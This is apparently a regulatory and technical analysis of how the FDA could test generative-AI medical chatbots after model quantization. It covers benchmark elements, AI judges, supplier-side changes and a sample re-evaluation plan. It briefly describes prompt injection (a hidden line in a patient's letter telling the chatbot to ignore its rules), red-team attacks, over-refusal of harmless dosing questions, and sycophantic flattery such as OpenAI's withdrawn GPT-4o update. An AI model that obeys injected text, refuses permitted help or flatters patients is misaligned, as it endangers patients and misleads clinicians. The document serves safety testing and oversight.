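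Binding rules may be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA took years to move from its 2019 discussion paper on AI devices to its main guidance, but authorized the first change control plans as early as 2020. Manufacturers may therefore see the FDA's new thinking in individual decisions before it appears in guidance.

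The FDA suggests rating each function of a device on two scales, one for how independently it acts and one for how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the first scale: giving information, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting autonomously. In examples that Innolitics summarizes, advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy rates low for harm, while advice about whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain rates high. The triage chatbot would rate high too, and adding "talk to your doctor" to its replies would not make them less directive.

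The FDA is also considering whether patient-facing functions carry more risk because, as Arnold & Porter explain, patients may be less able to judge an answer. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects to presuming this. It argues that a tool that collects information for a future appointment is much less risky than one that recommends an immediate change in medication. That is a fair point about patient-facing tools in general, but a chatbot that decides who needs an ambulance is close to the Chamber's riskier example. Covington adds that the FDA doesn't say how much testing each part of the grid would require, so a manufacturer can't use the grid to work out how many trials to run.

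### Ten elements to test

The FDA proposes ten elements for benchmark testing, and manufacturers would choose among them based on a device's intended use and risk. The descriptions below follow Innolitics' summary. The last column is an interpretation that does not come from the FDA.

| Element | What the tests would examine | Closest kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| S.1 Recognizing and escalating emergencies | How soon the device escalates, and whether it does so too rarely or too often | Both |
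| S.2 Staying within scope | Hostile prompts, manipulation, drift during long conversations, over-refusal | Behavioural |
| S.3 Calibration and deferring to clinicians | False confidence about disputed or outdated information | Both |
| E.1 Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special populations | Clinical |
| E.2 Gathering information | Follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early | Clinical |
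| E.3 Calculation and measurement | Doses by weight, unit conversions, implausible values | Clinical |
| E.4 Communication | Clarity, empathy, coercive language | Both |
| R.1 Robustness | Repeated runs, rephrased questions, long conversations | Both |
| R.2 Subgroup performance | Dialects, accents, literacy, demographic groups | Clinical |
| A.1 Conduct of AI agents | Safe planning, tool errors, human approval before irreversible steps | Behavioural |

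For S.1, the tester has to record when the chatbot escalates as well as whether it does. Suppose a patient describes signs of a stroke over five messages. The full-precision model sends the patient to the emergency department after the second message, and the 4-bit version does so after the fifth. A test that scored only the final advice would rate them equally. The FDA also wants to see whether a device avoids reassuring people too readily, and it counts needless escalation as a harm.

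S.2 covers direct attempts to persuade a device to exceed its limits. It also covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as a line in a patient's uploaded letter that tells the chatbot to ignore its rules. A third category is gradual drift, such as a conversation that begins with a headache and ends with advice on changing a prescription. Over-refusal also counts as a failure, so a chatbot can't pass by refusing everything.

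S.3 is partly about whether a device passes cases to a clinician when it should. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked chatbots to rate their confidence, and 95.6% of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies. A manufacturer that relied on low confidence ratings to trigger human review would have caught none of the 23. Quantization could also narrow the margin between two answers without changing the confident wording, so if the software provides the model's probabilities, the tester should check them as well as the stated confidence.

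The U.S. Chamber of Commerce would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognizing when to escalate, to broad claims of "competency". Task scores would make it easier to see what a quantized model had lost. But if the manufacturer listed only the tasks the chatbot is supposed to perform, the tests would not check whether it does things it must never do.

### Testing the device that patients use

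*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA's proposal to evaluate "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed" instead of the foundation model alone. This wording strongly suggests that results from the full-precision model would not be enough if patients use a 4-bit version, because the number format is part of the device's configuration.

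This principle could also help a manufacturer. Hall Render note that a foundation model may influence a device's refusals, but the device can have its own safeguards. If the 4-bit model stops refusing some requests but a separate filter blocks the resulting replies, the device as a whole might still pass. The manufacturer would have to test the filter on the quantized model's actual replies, which may differ from those the filter was built to catch.

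The FDA has not proposed pass marks. Lenz criticizes the paper for not explaining how manufacturers should set requirements for a device whose outputs vary, since acceptance criteria depend on those requirements. One option, reported in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), is to compare the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician. This suits ordinary triage, where a manufacturer could also use a non-inferiority test against the full-precision version. It suits hostile prompts less well. Patients may occasionally deceive a doctor, but people can try thousands of prompts on a model overnight and share one that works.

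### Three hard cases

If a patient describes a plan to die and the chatbot recommends an appointment next week, it has both missed an emergency, which is a clinical failure, and failed to protect a user from harm, which is a behavioural one. It is more useful to distinguish patients who disclose the danger from those who conceal it. Clinicians can write cases in which the patient describes the danger openly and measure the chatbot's sensitivity. They also need disguised cases, such as a casual question about how many tablets are in a packet, which an ordinary set of patient messages may not include.

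In all 23 missed emergencies in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, which covered several kinds of psychiatric crisis, the chatbot recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of an immediate one. The responses often acknowledged that the person was deteriorating badly, but justified the delay by citing the absence of active suicidal intent, current violence or another standard warning sign. These were borderline judgments. Quantization is most likely to change an answer when the model gives the alternatives similar probabilities, which suggests checking cases like these after a model is quantized.

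A random sample of conversations would be a poor way to detect such a change, because rare cases barely affect the average, as with rare findings on scans. If one conversation in 200 involves a risk of suicide, the manufacturer would have to collect about 600,000 conversations to find 3,000 that do. The manufacturer therefore has to write or select cases deliberately, even though this is a test of clinical performance.

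A parent asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give a toddler, and it refuses to discuss doses. A safety test that counts refusals as successes would pass this response. Clinically, the refusal is a failure if dosing questions are within the chatbot's intended use, because the parent may then guess the dose or leave the child in pain. If the manufacturer designed it only to decide how urgently someone needs care, the chatbot could reasonably direct the parent to the package label or a pharmacist, but refusing without any direction would still be a poor answer.

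Refusals can be analyzed like diagnostic test results, with dangerous requests in place of disease. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 dosing questions are dangerous, and the chatbot refuses 99% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. It would correctly refuse 99 questions and wrongly refuse 4,995, or about 50 wrong refusals for every correct one. If quantization raised the refusal rate for harmless questions from 5% to 10%, almost 5,000 more of them would go unanswered, and a test made up only of dangerous questions would not detect the change. The manufacturer should therefore test both the original and quantized models on pairs of similar questions, one safe and one dangerous.

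A chatbot may flatter a patient by agreeing when they wrongly insist that their chest pain is only indigestion. Standard medical questions may miss this failure because they state the symptoms neutrally. Hostile prompts may miss it too, because the patient sincerely wants reassurance and isn't attacking the chatbot. The FDA's emphasis on excessive reassurance under S.1 comes closest to covering it.

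A tester could present each case twice, once neutrally and once with the patient's mistaken explanation, and count how often the model's advice changes from correct to wrong when the explanation is included. Comparing that count before and after quantization would show whether the model had become easier to sway. Ferrara found that some heavily compressed models endorsed stereotypes more often, which is a reason to run this test, but agreeing with a stereotype in an article differs from agreeing with a patient about symptoms.

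### AI judges

Clinicians cannot realistically read thousands of free-text replies each time an engineer changes a number format, so testers often use another language model as a judge. According to the FDA's summary of an advisory committee meeting, agency scientist Dr. Badano said that expert review is clinically relevant but costly and subjective, and that automated review needs careful oversight. In its 2026 discussion paper, the FDA would require judges, including AI judges, to be independent of both the device's manufacturer and the model's developer.

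AI judges can do well on narrow tasks. Weilnhammer and colleagues used one to sort free-text recommendations by how soon they told the patient to seek an assessment. The judge agreed with two human coders 81.6% of the time, and the coders agreed with each other 82.6%.

Judging whether an answer is safe is harder. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of a pediatric decision-support system. AI judges, asked for a pass or fail, passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. In other work the paper cites, AI judges were good at detecting added or altered facts in clinical notes but little better than chance at noticing missing ones. Checking each required fact separately helped only partly. A judge with this weakness could miss a quantized chatbot's failure to tell a patient to return if the pain gets worse.

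High agreement with clinicians can hide such failures. Suppose clinicians rate five of 100 replies unsafe. A judge that passes all 100 agrees with them 95% of the time but detects none of the unsafe replies. The manufacturer therefore needs to measure the judge's sensitivity, the share of replies rated unsafe by clinicians that the judge also flags.

That sensitivity also changes the 3/n rule. If the judge detects a fraction d of unsafe replies and flags none in n trials, the upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/(n × d). With a perfect judge, 3,000 trials with no flags give a bound of 0.1%. If the judge detects 11% of unsafe replies, the best result in the pediatric test, the bound rises to about 0.9%. The manufacturer would then need roughly 27,000 trials with no flags for a bound of 0.1%, so improving the judge may take less work than running more tests.

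Adding more judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. In the pediatric study, panels of several models agreed with physicians no better than the best single judge did, and the judges agreed with one another more than with the physicians. Judges also tend to favor answers that agree with the user, so they could reward the flattery a tester is trying to detect. In an audit of three commercial programs that write clinical notes, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A tester comparing two versions of a chatbot should therefore use the same judge with the same instructions for both, and have clinicians review a random sample of the replies the judge passed.

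Another problem is that engineers who use the judge's scores to choose a quantization method may select the version whose mistakes the judge is worst at detecting. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the chosen version with the one it would replace, using cases that weren't used to make the choice and assessors who don't know which version produced each answer. They note that the FDA's PCCP guidance sets no validation thresholds for AI judges, and propose that manufacturers document this independent clinical evaluation under the Modification Protocol whenever a judge's scores determine an update.

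## When a supplier or a hospital compresses the model

A manufacturer can test a quantized model only if it knows that someone has quantized it. Under a PCCP, the manufacturer knows because it makes every change on the list. But many generative devices will rely on another company's foundation model, a general-purpose model on which many products are built. The company that runs the model, or a hospital that uses the device, may compress the model without involving the manufacturer.

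### A cloud provider lowers the precision

Suppose the triage chatbot sends each patient's message to a foundation model on a cloud provider's computers. The provider switches the model from 16-bit to 8-bit weights to serve more customers per chip. The model keeps its name and the manufacturer's software stays the same, so nobody outside the provider knows about the switch unless the provider announces it.

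The manufacturer is still responsible for the chatbot. According to Covington, the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices makes clear that the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished device. The FDA's quality rule generally doesn't apply to companies that make only components, but it does cover how manufacturers buy them. ISO 13485, the standard that the rule adopts, calls for a written agreement, where applicable, that the supplier will notify the buyer before making changes that affect whether the product still meets the buyer's stated requirements. If the contract specifies only a model name, switching to 8-bit weights may not breach any requirement.

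The manufacturer's own procedures may not prompt a test either, because the manufacturer hasn't changed the design. Patients could be using a different device from the one the FDA cleared, and no one would have judged whether the difference is significant.

The provider can run both versions of the model, but it lacks the chatbot's instructions, filters and clinical test cases. The manufacturer has those but loses access to the 16-bit version once the provider withdraws it. The manufacturer can keep a partial baseline by storing the authorized version's answers to every test case, along with the probabilities if the provider supplies them. But if testers later think of a better question, they can't find out how the old version would have answered it.

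In 2024, the FDA's advisory committee noted that manufacturers may struggle to supply evidence such as error rates and stress test results when a device uses a third-party foundation model.

### A model that is already quantized when downloaded

A manufacturer can avoid depending on a cloud provider by downloading an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published. Some of these models are available only in compressed form. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, store most of their weights in a 4-bit format, and OpenAI did not publish a 16-bit version. Other models are compressed by companies or volunteers, who upload their own copies.

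The manufacturer can usually read the number format from a downloaded quantized file, but it may not know which calibration text or settings the uploader used. If it builds the device on that file, the FDA reviews the quantized version, and quantization is not a later change that needs a plan. The risk is that the manufacturer relies on safety results the original developer published for the full-precision model. If the manufacturer replaces the full-precision model in an authorized device with a quantized download, it has changed the design and must follow the ordinary rules for doing so, even though someone else quantized the model.

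Testing is easier here than with a cloud service because anyone with the file can run it, and the file doesn't change. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, confirms that two people have the same version. If the full-precision model is public, testers can also count flips. The full-precision version of gpt-oss isn't public, so testers have to judge the model against fixed standards.

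### A hospital adapts a model to its own machines

A hospital that wants to save money or protect patients' privacy may run a model on its own computers and quantize it so that it fits. If the model is part of a device the hospital bought, the hospital's technical staff know that it was quantized, but the manufacturer and the FDA may not.

A hospital that quantizes a model itself could become legally responsible for the result. Under the FDA's quality rule, a remanufacturer is anyone who does something to a finished device that significantly changes its performance, safety specifications or intended use, and remanufacturers have the duties of a manufacturer. The word "significantly" is a problem here, as it is in the 510(k) rules, because the hospital has to quantize and test the model to find out whether it has become a remanufacturer. If the manufacturer offers a tested 4-bit setting and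 the hospital only selects it, the setting is part of the manufacturer's design.

The law is less clear when a hospital builds its own tool from an open-weight model. Whether the tool is a device depends on its intended use. FDA rules exempt licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers if they make or alter devices solely for their own practice, but it is uncertain how far this exemption extends to a hospital as an institution.

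A hospital can test on its own scanners and patients, which a manufacturer can't easily do, but it may have too few cases. With 100 confirmed cases of pneumonia and the flip rate from the earlier worked example, the interval around the change in sensitivity would extend about 4.6 points either way, which is too wide to establish a two-point margin even if losses and gains cancel out. The hospital could still run both versions on a year of stored scans and have a radiologist review every flip.

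Hospitals also differ in their resources. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centers examine AI tools closely themselves. The American Hospital Association warned of infrastructure and resource barriers, particularly at rural and safety-net hospitals, in comments on an earlier FDA request, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

### Documented changes in served models

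AI companies have published accounts of models that behaved differently after a change or when another company ran them. The most detailed are Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). Together AI, a cloud provider, and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, have also published information on this.

| Company and date | What happened | Effect | Was precision involved? |
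|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI, July 2024 | It offered Llama 3 models in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions under separate names | Customers could trade quality for speed and price | Yes, openly |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It updated GPT-4o with training that drew partly on users' ratings | The model flattered users, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days | No |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | It sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts | Some answers got worse | No |
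| Anthropic, August 2025 | It misconfigured some servers | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English answers | Not reported |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | New code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug | The software sometimes dropped the most probable token | Yes, because of a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit steps |
| Moonshot AI, 2025 | It compared other companies' services running its Kimi K2 model with its own | Some services made more errors when calling software tools | The comparison alone can't show this |

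These accounts are evidence that a served model can change without warning, but none describes a provider secretly quantizing one. Anthropic stated that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and its compiler bug involved the precision of a calculation, not compressed weights.

They also show how hard such changes are to detect. Anthropic's evaluations didn't reveal the degradation users were reporting, partly because its models often recover from isolated mistakes. OpenAI's automated tests and trials with users looked favorable. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery. Both companies had full access to their models, which a device manufacturer would not have.

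### The FDA's questions about change control

According to Crowell & Moring, the FDA's discussion paper considers deliberate modifications, gradual changes in a model, and updates by the developer of a third-party foundation model. The FDA's options range from internal documentation to prior authorization, and Question 22 is about which changes can stay within the manufacturer's quality system, as Innolitics explains.

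Prior authorization works only if someone can delay the change. A manufacturer that wants to quantize its own model can wait for the FDA's decision. If a cloud provider makes the change, the manufacturer can wait only if the provider keeps the old version running throughout the review.

In Question 24, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes that a supplier initiates. Covington reports that possible mechanisms include contracts and technical controls.

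The FDA mentions PCCPs as one way to manage changes, but Hall Render reports that the agency recognizes that changes to generative devices may be difficult to specify fully in advance. A new version of a foundation model could alter the chatbot's medical knowledge, tone and refusals at once, and the manufacturer can't describe that version before the supplier has built it. Quantization is easier to plan for. A manufacturer could list a supplier's move from 16-bit to 8-bit weights in its PCCP, with tests for each kind of harm. The manufacturer would still need notice of the move and time to run the tests before patients used the new version.

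The FDA is considering periodic re-benchmarking against thresholds set in advance, as well as re-benchmarking after a known change. The periodic tests are more useful for catching unannounced changes because they don't depend on anyone reporting one. But if the chatbot recognized 96% of emergencies at authorization and the threshold is 90%, a supplier's change could lower the rate to 91% and the chatbot would still pass. The manufacturer should also compare each result with the one at authorization.

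The FDA is also considering regular reviews of real conversations by independent clinicians, and asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before authorization in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which works for device companies, strongly favors this exchange because monitoring can catch failures that no earlier study could predict. Lenz is more skeptical. The FDA has suggested similar exchanges for other devices but has been reluctant to make them, and some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority. Unlike a study before release, monitoring also leaves patients using the altered device until someone notices the problem.

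### The foundation model master file

The FDA has also proposed a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File for third-party models. A foundation model's developer would send the FDA confidential information about the model, and a device manufacturer could, with the developer's permission, refer to the file in its own submission. An attorney interviewed by MedTech Dive compared this to an arrangement for drugs, in which a company that makes gel capsules can keep its recipe from the drug manufacturer but not from the FDA.

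Innolitics and Hall Render list what a file might contain, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare, results for different groups of patients, guardrails and the availability of audit logs. The item most relevant to compression is "update notification commitments", in which the developer would say how it will tell others about changes. Neither list mentions the number format, so the FDA would have to ask for it explicitly.

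Confidentiality limits how much the file would help. The FDA might learn that a supplier serves its model in 8 bits, but the manufacturer, which has to test the device, might not find out. The commitments would help only if the developer notified manufacturers as well as the FDA, and if the commitments also covered cloud companies that run the model under license.

Developers may also see little reason to take part. In Question 25, the FDA acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics suggests that developers could use disclosure to attract device companies as customers. That seems plausible for a developer that wants medical business, but less so for one that earns only a small share of its revenue from medical customers. A master file would not authorize the model for medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to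 prove that its own device is safe and effective.

### What the commenters want

Much of the disagreement in the more than 500 comments on the FDA's paper is about who should be responsible for a device's performance and how much new regulation it needs.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance. The groups argue that the tools' makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The argument is strong when the manufacturer controls the model. When a cloud provider controls it, the manufacturer may be unable to evaluate a change it hasn't heard about. Holding the manufacturer accountable therefore won't be enough unless the provider also has to share information.

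ATA Action, the advocacy arm of the American Telemedicine Association, also supports manufacturer accountability and wants the FDA to use PCCPs (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). It asks the FDA to compare a device with the care patients could realistically get without it, which in some areas means a wait of months or no care at all. By that standard, a 4-bit chatbot that is slightly less accurate but cheap enough for a rural clinic might be worth having. The comparison can help the FDA decide whether to authorize a device, but the FDA can't use it to tell whether a supplier has since made the device worse.

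The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants requirements to rise in proportion to risk and opposes sharp cutoffs that make small differences between devices very costly. The American Medical Association also calls for risk-based oversight in *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*.

Similar disagreements arose in earlier consultations. In January 2025, Al-Faruque's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* reported that AdvaMed, which represents device companies, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market. MedTech Dive reported that when the FDA later asked about monitoring AI devices in use, patients wanted stronger reporting and device companies wanted the agency to rely on its existing rules.

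The FDA's questions remain open. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September that the paper would inform future guidance. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) described the agency in early November as still planning to develop its policy.

### Version pinning

Version pinning means that a manufacturer keeps using one version of a model until it chooses to switch. Cloud developers often support this with dated model names. Pinning prevents a supplier from silently replacing the model with its successor, but a dated name may fix only the trained weights, not the format or software used to run them. Anthropic's 2025 bugs arose in the servers and software around its models, so they could have affected even customers who had pinned a version.

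In 2023 OpenAI began returning a short code with each answer that identified the computing setup behind the model. A customer who saw a new code knew that something had changed, but not what. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, lets customers filter providers by number format. The filter relies on what providers declare, and a provider that correctly declares 16-bit weights might still store the key-value cache in 8 bits.

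A manufacturer gets the strongest form of pinning by running its own copy of an open-weight model and fixing the serving software, settings and hardware. It then has to maintain that system, including security updates, and can't use models whose developers keep the weights private. A pinned cloud model lasts only until the supplier retires that version.

### Notice clauses

A contract can require the supplier to announce changes before making them. Hall Render advises companies to review their rights to audits and update notices, and the plans for incidents and loss of service. A clause that promises notice only of "new model versions" is too narrow to cover compression. A better one would require notice of changes to the format of the weights, activations and cache, and to the serving software and chips, early enough for the manufacturer to test them.

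Suppliers can't give notice of changes they don't know they have made. Anthropic didn't intend its compiler bug, so no clause could have made it warn customers beforehand, although one could require prompt notice once the supplier found the fault. A notice clause also binds only the company that signs it, so if the manufacturer buys access through a reseller, the reseller needs a matching agreement with whoever runs the model. A small device company may lack the bargaining power to get such terms.

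### Scheduled tests

A manufacturer can look for unannounced changes by sending the same test cases to the device on a schedule. In October 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether a nightly performance test would be enough to detect an unexpected change by a cloud provider.

How quickly a nightly test detects a problem depends on the size of the test and of the change. Suppose a triage chatbot normally misses 2% of test emergencies, and a switch to 4 bits raises this to 5%. The manufacturer tests it on 200 new emergency cases each night and investigates if it misses ten or more. Ordinary variation would cause two or three false alarms a year. After the switch, the test would raise an alarm on about 55% of nights, giving it a 91% chance of detecting the problem within three nights. But if the miss rate rose only to 2.5%, the test would typically take weeks to raise an alarm.

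Running the same 200 cases every night makes individual flips easier to notice, but the manufacturer can't simply require identical wording. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, mainly because the arithmetic changed slightly with the number of requests the server processed together. Testers should compare the recommended level of care, not the exact text, and measure how often that recommendation varies before any change. Including close calls would make the test more sensitive, as the 200 narrow-margin images did in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*.

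A scheduled test can also miss a fault that affects only some users. Anthropic's routing error initially affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. If a provider routed each request independently, a nightly run of 200 cases would have a 20% chance of never reaching the faulty servers, and on average only one or two cases would reach them. Tests spread through the day and across regions would detect more faults than one run at midnight, when the servers may be less busy.

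The choice of test cases matters as much as their number. Cases about ordinary symptoms won't reveal whether the model has stopped refusing requests it used to refuse, and short questions won't reveal damage from a compressed cache in long conversations. The supplier also sees the test cases on each run, so the contract should forbid training on them. The manufacturer can hold some cases back for investigating alarms.

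The manufacturer also needs a plan for responding to an alarm. If it has its own copy of the model, it can restore the previous version. The previous version of a cloud model may no longer be available, so a manufacturer that uses one needs a tested alternative, such as a second supplier or a setting that sends every patient to a nurse during the investigation.

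## Should every quantization trigger a safety re-evaluation?

Device regulators and AI laws mostly leave companies to decide whether quantizing a model calls for new safety tests. A duty to re-evaluate would remove that choice. Anyone who quantized a model already in use, or put a quantized copy of one into service, would first have to test its behaviour. They would then compare it with the version that testers had evaluated and withhold it if it missed a pass mark. The case for such a duty has five premises:

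1. A quantized model is a different version from the one that testers evaluated.
2. Its behaviour can get worse while its quality scores hold steady.
3. Testers can fix the relevant tests and pass marks in advance.
4. The tests cost little compared with the harm they prevent.
5. Some authority can require them.

This argument is an analysis, not a published proposal, and each premise faces a serious objection.

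### A different version

Quantization changes the numbers a model computes with, but this matters for re-evaluation only if earlier test results may no longer apply. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review of 705 studies, concludes that validation must follow "the complete deployed configuration through change". A new prompt, threshold or software library can alter clinically relevant behaviour even if the underlying model stays the same. Weight quantization changes the underlying model, so the principle applies at least as strongly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, warns that the case for deploying a system can lapse "without an obvious failure".

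A critic can reply that if any numerical difference creates a new version, so does a new graphics driver, or a busy server that processes more requests together. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) reports that grouping requests differently, without changing the model, changed the substance of 11% to 21% of the model's open-ended chat responses. In Prasad and Pal's tests, temperature caused more problems than quantization did. Requiring a re-evaluation after every such change would keep developers testing constantly, but requiring one only after quantization would look arbitrary.

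Testers can answer part of this objection by measuring ordinary variation first. They run the original model twice and count the decisions that differ between runs. Usama and Qadir call this count the self-disagreement floor. If the quantized model differs from the original no more often than the original differs from itself, those differences alone give little reason to think quantization has changed the model's behavior.

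A duty to re-evaluate needs a trigger that a company can recognize before it has any test results. A company usually knows when it is quantizing a model, but it can't know beforehand whether the effect will be significant. Tying the duty to quantization itself therefore avoids the circularity in the FDA's 2017 guidance. Lawmakers could add other recognizable triggers, such as changing the temperature or the cache format.

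Another assumption in the premise is that someone evaluated the original model properly. A poor evaluation would have the same flaws when repeated on a quantized model. Of the 705 imaging studies in the review, only 173 had confirmed independent external validation, and only ten reported evidence on calibration or uncertainty.

### Worse behaviour behind steady scores

The second premise has the best experimental support. Kadadekar and, separately, Xu and colleagues found models that lost many refusals while ordinary quality measures barely moved. *UniComp* (2026) compared pruning, quantization and distillation across 17 pairs of compression method and model. Truthfulness, robustness and ethics scores closely followed how much general performance the model retained, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90, but the correlation for safety was −0.04. With only 17 pairs, the true correlation for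 safety could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.45, but even at 0.45 a developer could not rely on performance scores to predict safety.

Many quantized models seem unharmed, though. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites work by Hong and colleagues in which moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or even improved trustworthiness compared with coarser compression, and notes that compression can strengthen refusals as well as weaken them. In *UniComp*, the safety scores of the LLaMA model held up well under compression. Kadadekar applied a release test to 45 quantized versions and rejected 14 of them, in a very uneven pattern:

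| Format | Versions tested | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 5 to 8 bits | 16 | 0 |
| GGUF, 4-bit | 6 | 1 |
| GGUF, 3-bit | 6 | 1 |
| GGUF, 2-bit | 6 | 3 |
| AWQ or GPTQ, 4-bit | 11 | 9 |

The first row is the strongest evidence against testing every quantization, but the sample is small, with 16 versions of six models. Even if those versions were independent, finding no rejections would be compatible with a true rejection rate as high as 17%. Kadadekar treats the 5-bit format only as a "conservative review floor", not as safe in general.

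The premise is only that behaviour *can* worsen, which is enough to justify a check but not a ban. The harmless cases matter more for deciding how much testing is reasonable. A company could skip the tests for those cases if it could identify them in advance, but it can't do that from the bit count alone. Xu and colleagues conclude that there is no universal safe bit-width for the key-value cache, because the precision at which refusals collapsed differed by up to four bits between model families.

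### Tests fixed in advance

Agreeing on tests before a change is harder for a chatbot than for an X-ray program, because nobody can test every message a chatbot might receive. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, recommends choosing test scenarios by risk to cover representative cases, boundary conditions, foreseeable misuse and rare failures with serious consequences.

A tester can write such a selection in advance. For hostile prompts, a plan can specify the attackers' goals and number of attempts without specifying the prompts' wording.

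Usama and Qadir have published a method for checking changes declared in advance, which they connect to PCCPs and the EU AI Act. Before training an update, the developer declares which inputs it should affect and publishes a cryptographic hash of the declaration, so that any later change to it can be detected. The developer then runs the old and new models on ordinary traffic. Any decision that changes on an input outside the declared region counts as leakage. The developer doesn't need to know the correct answers, because the test only compares the two models' decisions.

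The tests covered fine-tuning and similar updates, not quantization, which is a simpler case. A company that quantizes a model to save memory doesn't intend to change any decision, so the declared region is empty and leakage is the overall flip rate.

The method also lets a tester look at the results after every input and stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient, but this requires more data. If no decisions change, an ordinary fixed-size test needs 59 inputs to rule out a flip rate of 5% with 95% confidence, while the continuous version needs 158 by the paper's formula. Updates that the researchers had trained to stay close to the original model passed at the 5% level after a few hundred to a few thousand inputs.

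The method worked for multiple-choice questions and similar decisions but failed for open-ended chat, where no update passed. A plan for a chatbot therefore has to turn each reply into a decision that testers can compare, such as whether the chatbot sent the patient to an emergency department or supplied a dangerous dose.

### A sample plan for a triage chatbot

The following plan is an illustration that no regulator has approved, and its figures are assumptions chosen to show how the parts fit together. It covers a hypothetical chatbot that handles a million conversations a year, 2% of which are emergencies.

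The manufacturer may convert the weights from 16 to 4 bits using one named method, software version, group size and calibration set. It must keep the activations and key-value cache at 16 bits and may not change the prompts, filters, temperature or chip. Engineers may try several settings on development cases, but they must choose one before anyone opens the sealed test.

Testers run every case on the 4-bit version and twice on the authorized 16-bit version, to measure how much results ordinarily vary between runs of the same version. If the manufacturer has updated the chatbot since authorization, testers also run the cases on the version now in use, as Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend.

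**Tests and pass marks.** The first three rows are clinical tests and the rest are behavioural. Each margin applies to the worst end of the 95% confidence interval. The last column gives the chance that a 4-bit version passes if it is truly as good as the original.

| Test | Cases | Pass mark | Flips assumed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing emergencies | 3,000 | Loss of less than 1 percentage point | 2% | 97% |
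| Recognizing emergencies in each of three patient groups | 500 per group, from the same 3,000 | Loss of less than 3 points in every group | 2% | 99% |
| Sending non-emergencies to an emergency department | 2,000 | Rise of less than 1 point | 1% | 99% |
| Handling dangerous requests safely | 5,000 | No more than one unsafe reply | Not applicable | 92% |
| Refusing harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones | 2,000 | Rise of less than 2 points | 4% | 99% |
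| Giving in to a patient's mistaken reassurance in a long conversation | 1,000 | Rise of less than 4 points | 10% | 98% |

The fourth test has an absolute pass mark, which the 16-bit version must also have met. With one unsafe reply in 5,000, the upper bound on the true rate is just under 0.1%, if the requests are independent and the AI judge catches 95% of unsafe replies. The 92% chance of passing assumes that the 4-bit version gives an unsafe reply to one request in 10,000. A stricter pass mark of no unsafe replies would reject such a version more than a third of the time.

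Human and automated attackers then try to produce 40 forbidden outcomes, making 500 attempts at each outcome on each version. The 4-bit version fails if they achieve more than three outcomes that they didn't achieve with the 16-bit version, or even one new outcome that is life-threatening.

Under the stop rule, the manufacturer may not release a version that misses any pass mark. It may correct the conversion and try once more, on a reserve set of cases, because, as Abou Mrad and colleagues point out, a sealed set is no longer independent once its results guide revisions. After a second failure, the manufacturer must abandon the plan and file an ordinary submission. Allowing a second attempt roughly doubles the chance that a harmful version passes a given test by luck.

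If the 4-bit version passes, it starts in what the FDA calls shadow deployment, which Arnold & Porter describe as running a device in a live workflow without affecting care. After a week, the manufacturer switches patients to the 4-bit version and keeps the 16-bit version running in the background. Nurses review each conversation in which the two versions disagree about whether the patient has an emergency.

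The manufacturer withdraws the 4-bit version if, at any point in the first 2,000 emergencies, it has missed 13 more that the original version recognized than it has recognized that the original missed. If the versions disagree on 2% of emergencies but are equally good overall, the manufacturer would wrongly withdraw the 4-bit version about 4% of the time. If the 4-bit version's true recognition rate is one percentage point lower, the manufacturer would withdraw it about 90% of the time. The manufacturer also withdraws it after any confirmed reply that could have killed someone.

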